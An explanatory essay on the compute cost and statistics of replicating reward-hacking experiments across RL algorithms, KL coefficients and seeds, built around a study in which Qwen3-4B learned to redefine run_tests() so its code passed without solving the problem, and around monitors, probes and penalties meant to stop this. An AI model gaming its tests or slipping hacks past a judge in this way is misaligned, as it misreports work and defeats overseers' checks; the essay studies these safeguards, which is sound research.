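# What it costs, and what it proves, to repeat reward-hacking experiments across optimizers, KL coefficients and seeds

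## What is varied when a reward-hacking experiment is repeated

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and a training rule adjusts the first model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers apply it to language models already trained on large amounts of text, usually to improve their mathematics, programming or instruction following. The score, which researchers call the reward, only stands in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed instead of doing the intended task.

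A countermeasure is a change to training meant to reduce reward hacking. To test one, researchers train a model with and without it and compare how often each version hacks. They usually do this with one training algorithm, one strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, and a few random seeds. Some would like every such test repeated across several values of all three. How much this would show depends on what each of the three does in a training run.

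### A model that can overwrite its own tests

*Steering RL Training*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on medium and hard programming problems from the Leetcode website. The training code checks each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), which contains the test cases. If the model's solution also defines run_tests(), that definition replaces the original, so the solution passes even if the new function does nothing. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

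Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It learned to hack within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems passed only the model's own version of the tests, and another 14% solved the problem correctly but overwrote the function anyway. The same training with the loophole closed produced almost no hacking.

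The researchers then tried several countermeasures. One penalizes any answer that a monitor flags as a hack. Another, screening, leaves flagged answers out of the update. A third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that presents the hack as acceptable, in the hope that the model will not hack when the instruction is absent. Each countermeasure is one arm, or condition, of the experiment. Training with no countermeasure and training with the loophole closed are also arms.

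When the monitor had access to the true tests, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. The researchers trained three seeds, all with GRPO. The penalty may well beat screening with other algorithms too, but runs with a single algorithm cannot show whether its advantage depends on GRPO.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers (16 in the coding study), choosing words partly at random so that the answers differ. The reward code scores each answer. The trainer then turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than a reference level called the baseline, and adjusts the model's weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for any one answer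 taken alone, a positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a hard problem. Three are honest attempts that fail and earn 0. The fourth replaces run_tests() and earns 1. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives the hack an advantage of +0.75 and each honest failure −0.25. The update therefore makes replacing run_tests() more likely and honest attempts slightly less likely. A correct solution in place of the hack would have received the same advantage.

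### The objective and the KL coefficient

Most of these training methods share one objective. They look for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer π writes, r is the reward, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The KL divergence is the average, over answers from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the answer to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as π favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The KL coefficient, β, sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

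Setting the KL coefficient β to 0 removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) defend this choice for tasks with rule-based checks in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that the penalty is meant to keep the model in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, which isn't a concern when a fixed rule determines the reward. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. Many others have dropped it too, including reasoning projects described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

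The run_tests() loophole does not fit this argument well, because the check there was a fixed rule and still stopped measuring correctness once the model began writing kinds of answers that the check's designers had not guarded against. On the other hand, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that the penalty slows training and limits how much a model can learn.

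A small calculation shows why both camps are partly right. For any β above zero, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r/β). Suppose the model never solves a problem honestly, and the reference model overwrites the tests in one of every thousand answers. With a large coefficient, β = 1, the optimal model hacks 0.27% of the time. At β = 0.2 it hacks about 13% of the time, and at β = 0.04 practically always. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, so a small coefficient may still delay a hack that it would not prevent in the long run. A large coefficient does prevent the hack, but it holds back honest solutions equally. A correct solution that the reference model finds once in a thousand tries would also stay at 0.27%, because the penalty depends on distance from the reference model, whether that distance comes from cheating or from learning.

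### Where the algorithms differ

A policy-optimization algorithm is the rule that turns rewards into updates to the model being trained, which is called the policy. The best known for language models are PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), REINFORCE and its leave-one-out version RLOO, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), and two revisions of GRPO called Dr. GRPO and DAPO. The table gives their usual published forms.

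| Algorithm | Baseline | Further scaling | Clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Prediction by a second, trained model | None in the formula | Same limit up and down | Inside the reward |
| REINFORCE | Running average of rewards | None | None | Inside the reward |
| RLOO | Mean of the other answers in the group | None | None | Inside the reward |
| GRPO | Mean of the group | Divides by the group's standard deviation and by each answer's length | As in PPO | Separate term in the update |
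| Dr. GRPO | Mean of the group | None | As in PPO | Left out |
| DAPO | Mean of the group | Divides by the group's standard deviation and by the group's total length | Looser limit upward | Left out |

PPO's second model, the critic, predicts the reward still to come at each point in an answer. It takes up a lot of memory. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four models in memory at once under PPO. They argue that a language model that has been pre-trained and then fine-tuned on example answers is stable enough to do without the critic. The other algorithms get their baseline from averages instead of a critic.

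GRPO, which appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the group's mean reward and then also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards within the group vary. In the group of four above, the standard deviation is 0.43. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which skips the division.

| Rewards in the group | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
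|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 and three of −0.58 | +0.75 and three of −0.25 | +1.00 and three of −0.33 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | two of +1.00, two of −1.00 | two of +0.50, two of −0.50 | two of +0.67, two of −0.67 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |

The RLOO column is the Dr. GRPO column multiplied by 4/3. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for a group of G answers, the RLOO values are always the Dr. GRPO values multiplied by G/(G − 1). Because this factor is constant, a change of learning rate can offset it. Repeating a Dr. GRPO experiment with RLOO therefore changes almost nothing if clipping and the KL penalty are treated the same way in both.

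Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gives relatively more weight to lopsided groups. Bay and Yearick prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update for a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. If a hack turns up once among 16 answers and the rest fail, the group's update is about 48% as large as an evenly split group's under GRPO, and about 23% as large under Dr. GRPO. So GRPO should amplify a rare hack more than Dr. GRPO does, relative to the rest of the batch. Experiments would have to show whether this makes a model hack sooner in a real run. Separately, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced overconfident probability forecasts to the division in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*.

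Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effect of countermeasures. If a monitor catches the hack in the group of four and a penalty cuts its reward from 1 to −1, GRPO gives the hack an advantage of −1.73. A harsher penalty that cut the reward to −5 would give the same advantage, because the standard deviation grows in step with the penalty. Under Dr. GRPO, the two penalties produce advantages of −0.75 and −3.75. So a penalty size tuned under one algorithm may have a different effect under the other, or in some groups no effect at all. If the trainer instead screens out the hack and averages over the three remaining failures, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

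Keeping β fixed while switching between GRPO and Dr. GRPO also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty when the penalty is a separate term in the update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges the reward term but not the penalty. In the group of four, the reward term is 2.3 times larger under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO.

The other normalization is by length. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the example of a group whose answers contain 17 tokens (words or parts of words) in all. Each token of a five-token answer gets a weight of 1/5 under GRPO, 1/17 under DAPO and 1 under Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's version favours short answers among correct ones and penalizes wrong answers less when they are long. They also found division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's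 formula does not contain it, so an algorithm's name does not fully determine what the code computes.

Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. The trainer compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer, and stops rewarding further movement once the ratio passes a limit, commonly 0.8 or 1.2. *DAPO* (2025) shows that this leaves little room for rare behaviour to increase, since a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 to leave more room for unlikely tokens. It also discards groups in which every answer earned the same reward and samples new ones until the batch is full. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% on a large set of mathematics problems when the model writes eight answers per prompt.

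How much clipping matters depends on the number of updates per batch, which papers mention only in passing. The ratio that clipping limits starts at 1 for each new batch, so a trainer that makes only one update per batch never reaches the limit. *DeepSeekMath* reports one update per batch, and *DAPO* reports 16. Ahmadian and colleagues, training on human preferences, found that the limit applied less than 5% of the time and that removing it made no meaningful difference.

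Researchers use "optimizer" for two different things. Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO an unbiased optimizer, meaning the algorithm that determines what the update should favour. *DAPO* lists the AdamW optimizer in its training details, meaning the numerical routine that applies the resulting gradients to the model's weights. Either can change without the other. The dispute over replication concerns the algorithms, so from here on "optimizer" means the policy-optimization algorithm, and AdamW and its relatives are called numerical optimizers.

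### What a seed changes

A configuration is one combination of algorithm, KL coefficient and other training settings, excluding the seed. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. Repeating the experiment with a new seed changes the order of the prompts and the random draws by which the model picks each word. If the researchers train an adapter (a small set of added weights) instead of the full model, as in the coding study, the new seed also changes the adapter's starting values. The base model, the set of problems, the reward code with its loophole, the countermeasure and the configuration stay the same.

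Even these seemingly small changes can affect the result, because chance helps determine when a model first hacks. If 0.09% of its answers initially contain a hack or attempted hack, a thousand independent answers will contain none about 41% of the time. In one run, the model may therefore produce a hack within the first few steps and have it reinforced, while in another run with identical settings it may not produce one until much later, after it has already improved at honest solutions.

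The difference between seeds can also be larger than the effect of a setting. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed GRPO's normalization choices one at a time on a one-billion-parameter model and ran two seeds of each variant. The two Dr. GRPO seeds finished 0.003 and 0.018 above the standard version in accuracy, so the average lead of about 0.01 was smaller than the 0.015 gap between them. The standard version's figure came from one seed. In another part of the study, with a prompt that contained no worked examples, two seeds of the same configuration differed by a factor of seven.

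### Reruns, new seeds and new configurations

"Replication" covers several activities that test different things. The simplest is to run the same code again with the same seed. This checks that the released code and data produce the reported result, and it can expose a missing file or an undocumented setting. It says little about chance, since it repeats the same random choices as far as the hardware allows. (Parallel processors can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, so even this kind of rerun may drift from the original.)

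Repeating the experiment with new seeds shows how much the result varies by chance within one configuration. Running GRPO with a hundred seeds at one KL coefficient could give a very precise estimate of a countermeasure's effect in that setting, but it would not show the effect under PPO.

Repeating the experiment with a different algorithm or a different β tests whether the conclusion holds in other configurations. The new configuration may change how often the model hacks without a countermeasure, so researchers have to rerun the untreated arm as well as the treated one. If they run each arm only once, they cannot tell an effect of the new configuration from an effect of the seed.

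Researchers can also change the task or the model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* varies the task, covering three environments in which Qwen3-4B hacks, including a medical chat where flattery earns reward. Repeating an experiment on a single task across algorithms, coefficients and seeds cannot replace testing on other tasks or models.

The strict proposal is to require a full grid, which runs every combination of algorithm, KL coefficient and seed for every arm. Two arms, three algorithms, three values of β and three seeds require 54 training runs, against six for the same arms and seeds in a single configuration. Supporters can point to cases like the penalty whose size matters under Dr. GRPO but cancels out under GRPO, a difference that a test in one configuration would not reveal. Critics can respond that for pairs like Dr. GRPO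 and RLOO, a second set of runs may nearly duplicate the first, and that some small teams could not afford 54 runs. The two sides disagree about how much researchers would learn about the countermeasure from each additional run, and whether they would learn more by using the same compute differently.

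## What a full grid of runs costs

The cost of a full grid is mostly multiplication:

cost = (arms × algorithms × KL values × seeds) × GPU-hours per run × price per GPU-hour + tuning + failed runs + evaluation + judge fees

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The product in brackets is the number of runs. The items after it are harder to estimate and can be larger than they look. *Steering RL Training*, in which Aria Wong and colleagues watched Qwen3-4B learn to overwrite run_tests(), has a public bill of $7,909. The reported runs account for at most about 40% of it.

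### The price of one run

A run without a monitor took about three hours on four Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs (141 GB of memory each), or 12 GPU-hours. Some countermeasures used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and flags likely hacks. Those runs needed a fifth GPU to store the activations and took about 3.5 hours, or 17.5 GPU-hours. They cost about $60 each, or $3.43 per GPU-hour. At that rate, a run without a monitor costs about $41.

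The smallest useful comparison has two arms, one configuration and three seeds. Its six runs take 72 GPU-hours and cost about $250. If a reviewer asks for the same comparison under three algorithms and three values of β, with five seeds in each configuration, the total rises to 90 runs, 1,080 GPU-hours and about $3,700. On a single machine with four GPUs, the six runs finish in 18 hours and the 90 runs take more than eleven days.

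The number of runs is the number of algorithms times the number of KL coefficients times the number of seeds, so the same addition costs more in a large grid than in a small one. A sixth seed would add 18 runs to the 90 and cost about $740. A fourth algorithm would add 30 runs and cost about $1,230, excluding tuning.

Studies of countermeasures also tend to have more than two arms. Wong and colleagues compared about fifteen. With a dozen arms, the full grid grows to 540 runs, 6,480 GPU-hours and about $22,200, assuming that eleven countermeasures share one set of untreated runs. If eleven teams each ran a separate two-arm grid, they would need 990 runs in total, because each team would train the untreated arm again.

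### Rental prices in late 2026

Wong and colleagues rented their GPUs in November and December 2025, and a year later the same hardware costs about twice as much. The H200's rental price was $6.88 per GPU-hour on 28 November 2026, up 14.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Design | Runs | GPU-hours | At $3.43 | At $6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
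| 2 arms, 1 configuration, 3 seeds | 6 | 72 | $250 | $500 |
| 12 arms, 1 configuration, 3 seeds | 36 | 432 | $1,480 | $2,970 |
| 2 arms, 3 algorithms, 3 β values, 5 seeds | 90 | 1,080 | $3,700 | $7,430 |
| 12 arms, 3 algorithms, 3 β values, 5 seeds | 540 | 6,480 | $22,200 | $44,600 |

Using older chips offsets some of the increase. The H100, which has 80 GB of memory, rented for $2.95 on the same date, so it is cheaper unless a run needs more than 2.3 times as many GPU-hours on it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that about 300 steps of GRPO with Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems took about 28 hours on one H100. That run would now cost about $83, as would Wong's 12 GPU-hours on H200s. The two workloads differ too much to compare the chips, but about $80 seems a fair current price for one run with a model of this size.

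The quoted price also depends on how it is measured. In mid-October, the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Individual listings vary more. On Vast.ai, where Wong and colleagues spent most of their money, the lowest listed price for one version of the older A100 doubled within a week in November, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. EconoTimes recorded weekly increases for the H100 and H200, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. A team planning a grid months ahead can estimate its GPU-hours fairly well, but its dollar estimate may be off by a factor of two.

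### Why the bill was larger than the sum of the runs

Wong asked for reimbursement through Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects. He listed $6,300 for Vast.ai, $725 for a second rental company called Runpod, and $884 for calls to a judge model. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, commented there that the amount was high because reinforcement learning needs so much compute.

The GPU rental alone cost $7,025. The study reports around 50 training runs, made up of about fifteen arms with three seeds each and a handful of single runs on other versions of the loophole. At $60 for each of the six runs that used the probe and $41 for each of the others, the reported runs should have cost about $2,200. The team therefore paid for more than three times as much GPU time as its results directly required.

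Manifund lists the spending by supplier, so its breakdown doesn't show what the other $4,800 bought. Much of it probably went to building the experiment, which involves finding a loophole that the model discovers unaided, choosing the training length and fixing the code, all on rented machines billed by the hour whether or not they are training. A team that reused the finished code would avoid part of this expense, but would face some of it again with every new algorithm.

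Verma advises expecting the first one to three runs of a project to fail, through a crash, a faulty configuration or a collapse in training, and adding 20–30% to the budget. These early failures come with each new setup and do not increase with the number of seeds. Three of them add 50% to a six-run experiment but only 3% to a 90-run grid. If each of the grid's three algorithms has three failures of its own, they add 10%.

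Verma recommends immediately stopping a run that collapses at step 30, which would save 85% of the GPU time in a 200-step run. Reward hacking can take longer to appear. Qwen3-4B took 80 to 100 steps to learn the run_tests() hack, so a run that looks healthy at step 50 has not yet tested the countermeasure.

Researchers also have to separate runs that broke from runs in which the countermeasure failed. It is reasonable to repeat a run that stopped because the machine ran out of memory. But if a model stops solving problems while training against a monitor, the countermeasure may be the cause. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, the follow-up by Wong, Joshua Engels and Nanda, counts such runs as failures of the countermeasure. Repeating them until one succeeds would cost money and hide a result.

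Evaluation took little compute compared with training in the coding study. Wong and colleagues sampled ten answers per test problem. At that rate, testing a trained model on the follow-up's 238 problems, once with the loophole and once without it, takes about 4,800 answers, while a 200-step training run takes 51,200. Evaluation is a much larger share of the work for models that use tools over several turns. Verma describes a search agent that needed 68 minutes for one full validation and about 50 seconds for a training step. Validating it too often could add 40–70% to the length of a run.

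### Judge fees

The $884 paid for Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model used as a judge to flag hacks in the answers during training. Only two arms used it, with three seeds each. Each of those six runs produced 256 answers per step for 200 steps, and the judge read all 51,200 once. If the whole $884 went on those runs, the judge cost $147 per run, three and a half times as much as the GPUs. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the team also paid for judge calls while choosing its instructions.

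In the 90-run grid, a countermeasure built on this judge would be active in 45 runs. The judge's fees for those runs could reach $6,600, compared with $3,700 for the GPU time of all 90. For some countermeasures, a budget based only on GPU-hours could therefore leave out most of the cost.

A cheaper judge helps, but it still has to read every output. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, most judge runs used Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model reached through a paid service. Each coding run was 400 steps long and needed 102,400 verdicts. A run took 8 to 12 GPU-hours, and most of that variation came from waiting for the judge to respond, while the rented GPUs still cost the same.

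The untreated arm sometimes needs a judge too. The follow-up's medical chat environment has no test cases to run, so a model compares each answer with a physician's reply and then with the diagnosis the patient suggested. These two calls per answer add up to about 205,000 per run, even without a countermeasure. The biography environment takes three calls per answer: one to extract the factual claims, one to check them against Wikipedia and one to grade the writing. To limit the cost, the researchers cut each Wikipedia text to about its first 2,000 tokens. Judge calls like these add fees to every run in the grid, whereas a reward based on unit tests uses only processor time.

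### What another algorithm adds

Each algorithm needs its own tuning, which the formula omits because it counts a switch from GRPO to PPO as one more value in a list. GRPO and Dr. GRPO, for example, scale their updates differently, so the same learning rate trains at different speeds under the two. The follow-up tuned its training settings once, on the coding problems, and kept them fixed for every environment and countermeasure, which was reasonable because every run used GRPO. A fair grid with three algorithms needs at least three rounds of tuning.

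Trying five learning rates for each of three algorithms, with one seed each, takes 15 runs and about $620. The best learning rate may also shift with β, and tuning it separately for all nine combinations of algorithm and β takes 45 runs and about $1,850, half the cost of the grid. If the countermeasure is a penalty, its size needs tuning as well, since GRPO cancels differences in penalty size that Dr. GRPO passes on to the model.

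Reusing GRPO's settings everywhere would save this money but undermine the comparison. If a penalty then fails under PPO, the cause may be the penalty or a learning rate that never suited PPO, and five more seeds would confirm the failure without showing which. Some settings do not carry over. Verma's catalogue of failures includes GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits the change in the probability of a whole answer instead of each token. GSPO broke down at the first step with GRPO's usual clipping limit of 0.2 and needed a limit of about 0.0003.

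Under PPO, the trainer also has to store, run and update the critic. For a critic the size of Qwen3-4B, the weights alone take about 8 GB, and training all of them with AdamW in the usual mixed precision takes around 64 GB. The critic may therefore rule out the cheaper 80 GB GPUs, unless the team trains only a small adapter for it. The critic also needs its own learning rate. If it makes PPO runs 50% longer, the 30 PPO runs in the grid need another 180 GPU-hours. Runs with β at zero use somewhat less compute, since they need no reference model. The "GPU-hours per run" in the formula is therefore an average over configurations that may differ quite a bit.

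Debugging is the least predictable item. Verma went through five versions of a search agent built on Qwen3-4B before finding one whose training did not collapse or degrade into noise. A larger coding agent went through six versions, each meant to fix the previous one's failure. The fifth collapsed around step 20, and the sixth stayed stable for 146 steps but did not learn. Verma also tried a variant that normalizes each component of the reward separately. One attempt failed, the next was unstable, another ran out of memory around step 213, and the last reached about step 250 without learning. Given these failures, the 20–30% allowance looks low for an algorithm that a team has never used. In a full grid, an algorithm with these problems would delay a third of the planned runs.

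A rough budget for the 90-run grid might therefore start with 1,080 GPU-hours and add 180 for tuning one learning rate per algorithm and 180 for PPO's critic. A 25% allowance for failures brings the total to 1,800. At Wong's rate this costs about $6,200, compared with $3,700 for the original 1,080 hours. At the H200 price of late November it costs about $12,400. Judge fees are extra. The estimate assumes that the environment, the reward code and the countermeasure already work, which was not true when Wong and colleagues began.

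### Engineers and AI agents

The countermeasure's code also has to work under every algorithm. Wong and colleagues modified the GRPO code in Verl, an open-source training library, to store activations and remove flagged answers from the update. With GRPO, screening means taking an answer out of its group. PPO has no groups, so experimenters must decide whether the critic should still learn from answers the monitor removed. They face a similar decision about the running average in REINFORCE. Each decision slightly changes what "screening" means, so it needs thought and testing as well as code.

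This labour can cost more than the computing. Suppose an engineer costs $3,000 a week and needs a week for each of the two added algorithms. That comes to $6,000, which is more than the rental cost of all 90 runs at Wong's rate. For the largest grid in the table, with 540 runs, the same two weeks would be a small part of the total cost.

AI coding agents can now write and debug much of this code. If they made the labour nearly free, compute would be the main constraint, as it already seems to have been for one small team in 2026. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* credits Wong alone with building the environments, training every model and doing all the analysis. The coding environment had at least twenty arms with ten seeds each, so it took at least 200 runs and 1,600 GPU-hours. The researchers mention money and resources, not staff time,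 when explaining what they left out. They extended the runs on the easiest problems from 400 to 800 steps but could not afford to extend the others, and they stopped the biography runs at 200 steps partly because resources were limited.

A language model also did part of the analysis. It read answers from the training runs and proposed features that might help a hack get past the judge, such as an explanation placed after the code. It then scored the answers for each feature. A person would have needed weeks to read the thousands of transcripts.

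This evidence comes from a project that used only one algorithm, so Wong never had to make PPO train properly or rewrite screening for it. Those tasks account for most of the labour a full grid adds, and they are where an agent might save the most. But an agent also has to test its repairs, and many of the failures in Verma's catalogue appear only after dozens or hundreds of training steps. If an agent tries ten repairs where an engineer would have tried three, the project could spend more on GPUs while spending less on wages.

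Agents can save compute when the answer is already in the records of earlier runs. Verma reports 22 findings from two late projects that mostly re-examined saved models and logs, using a small fraction of the compute that new experiments would have needed. An agent could do much of this work. But it could not learn from GRPO logs how a countermeasure behaves under PPO, so answering that question would still take the 1,080 GPU-hours.

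Using less GPU time per step doesn't necessarily reduce the total. The coding runs in the follow-up needed at most about half as much GPU time per step as the earlier ones, but the team doubled the number of steps and went from three seeds to ten.

### Larger models

All these figures are for a small model that writes at most 1,536 tokens per answer, and whose reasoning mode Wong and colleagues had switched off to save money. Runs with larger models that reason at length take far more compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run when comparing training methods on an eight-billion-parameter model, and 100,000 for their longest run. Ninety runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each would take 1.44 million GPU-hours.

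Their GPUs were Nvidia GB200s. EconoTimes reported a price of $9.52 per GPU-hour for the closely related B200 in late November 2026. At that price, the 90-run grid would cost about $13.7 million and the six-run comparison more than $900,000. One failed run would waste about $150,000 if nobody stopped it early, and trying five learning rates for a single algorithm would cost about $760,000.

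## What additional seeds reveal

Adding a seed is the simplest way to repeat a reward-hacking experiment, because it needs no new code or tuning. It is also informative, because luck can determine whether a countermeasure seems to work at all.

### Three seeds per countermeasure

Wong and colleagues used three seeds per arm in their first run_tests() study. They counted a training run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct solutions in a training step, and every run without a countermeasure met that criterion.

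In most runs with a monitor, hacking either stayed close to zero or broke out and reached 40–60% of answers. This makes averages misleading. In one arm, the researchers simulated a monitor that gave the right verdict 90% of the time and penalized every answer it flagged. Hacking averaged 15% across the three runs, but only one of them had hacked. If the other two stayed near zero, the model in that run hacked in about 45% of its answers.

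The same arm shows how chance can affect whether training leads to hacking. Code that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5, while a successful hack earned 3.5. The penalty subtracted 3, so a flagged hack earned no more than an honest failure. But the simulated monitor missed one hack in ten at random, and those hacks earned the full 3.5. In the run that went wrong, a few hacks avoided the penalty around step 50. That raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all answers, so training made hacking more likely. By about step 100, hacks made up 20% of the answers and earned 0.8 on average, still more than an honest failure. Another run might have gone differently, since the monitor has a 35% chance of catching all ten hacks if ten appear early.

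Other monitors also gave mixed results. With a probe, no run hacked under the penalty, but one of three hacked under screening. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, two of the three screening runs hacked. A team that ran only one seed with the Haiku judge and screening would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of reporting a success.

Results from inoculation prompting, which relies on the model hacking during training, varied widely between runs. Some models rarely hacked in the evaluation, while others had learned the hack almost completely. In one run the model did not learn to hack during training, so that run could not test whether the instruction keeps hacking from carrying over to evaluation.

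Wong and colleagues concluded that penalties suppress hacking better than screening. They tested each method with five monitors and three seeds per monitor, for 15 runs per method. Hacking exceeded 20% in one penalty run and four screening runs. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to penalties would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The results therefore favour penalties but are inconclusive, even after pooling monitors of very different quality.

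### Ten seeds per countermeasure

The ICLR 2026 conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added the medical chat environment and listed variability across training runs as one of the remaining challenges. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* then increased the number of seeds to ten and usually measured success by the share of runs with reward hacking.

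With no countermeasure, all ten runs hacked on the standard coding problems and six of ten hacked on an easier set. An experiment with three seeds per set might not have shown this difference. If each run on the easier set has a 60% chance of hacking, all three will hack 22% of the time, and the easier problems would then look as bad as the standard ones.

Even ten seeds leave some doubt. If both sets were equally prone to hacking, a gap at least this large would appear in the same direction with probability 0.04 (the one-sided p-value), or in either direction with probability 0.09. The researchers got a clearer answer from the step at which hacking began, which is lost when counting only whether each run hacked. Hacking started about 70 steps later on the easier problems (p < 0.001).

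The ten seeds also helped show why researchers should test a countermeasure on seeds that were not used to develop it. Wong and her co-authors trained a probe on answers from the first three untreated runs and then used it as a monitor. When they repeated training with the same three seeds, and so with the problems in the same order, no run hacked and the probe's scores did not drift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by −0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least as much as those of a probe trained on unrelated data.

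The larger number of seeds doesn't explain every difference between the two studies. In the earlier study, a probe penalty kept all three runs from hacking, while in the later one most runs with a probe penalty hacked. But the later study also trained for twice as many steps and built its standard probe from different kinds of data, so seven more seeds of the original experiment might also have shown no hacking.

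The summary of the results also became more cautious. The ICML 2026 abstract says that better monitor designs cut hacking rates across seeds from 70–100% to 0% in the medical chat and biography environments. The November text says that some countermeasures reduced hacking to its level before training.

### What a clean record proves

When each run either hacks or doesn't, it takes many runs to show that a countermeasure is reliable. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of all runs with a given configuration. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

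upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none of which hacked | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a record if the true failure rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% |
| 59 | 5% | Almost zero |

Three clean runs are therefore compatible with a countermeasure that fails more than half the time. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 5% takes 59 clean runs, which would have cost about $2,400 at the $41 per run that Wong and colleagues paid for training without a probe or a judge.

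The problem gets worse when a study compares many countermeasures and highlights the best. Suppose a study tests ten countermeasures on three seeds each, and each countermeasure fails in 30% of runs. About three of the ten will show no failures by luck, and readers are most likely to adopt those.

Showing that a countermeasure has some effect is much easier. Suppose all three untreated runs hack and none of the three treated runs does. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce this split. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs hack, and only one puts all three in the untreated arm, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. No result with three seeds per arm can give a lower p-value. With five seeds per arm, there are 252 ways, and the same all-or-none split gives a p-value of about 0.004.

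The extra seeds also make the comparison less sensitive to a single run. If one treated run hacks, the p-value rises to 0.20 with three seeds per arm but only to 0.02 with five. Five seeds per arm may be enough to establish an effect when the countermeasure usually works and the hack nearly always appears without it.

Ranking two countermeasures that both usually work takes far more runs. Researchers need about 60 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 30%. Three seeds will almost never be enough to show that one good countermeasure is more reliable than another.

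### Outcomes measured on a scale

Some outcomes vary by degree, such as the share of coding problems that a trained model solves. For these, the number of seeds needed in each arm is roughly

n ≈ 2 (z_α/2 + z_power)² σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference the researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation between runs differing only in seed. The two z values set the risk of error. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, z_α/2 is 1.96. The other z value is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and 1.28 for a 90% chance.

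Verma applies the formula to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds. Hardly anyone runs 99 seeds, though many published improvements from reinforcement learning are about 2 points.

The answer depends heavily on σ, which varies widely between experiments. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using example answers instead of reinforcement learning. After comparing several datasets and training recipes, they repeated one configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gap between the best and worst seed was larger than any effect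 they had measured from a single run, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

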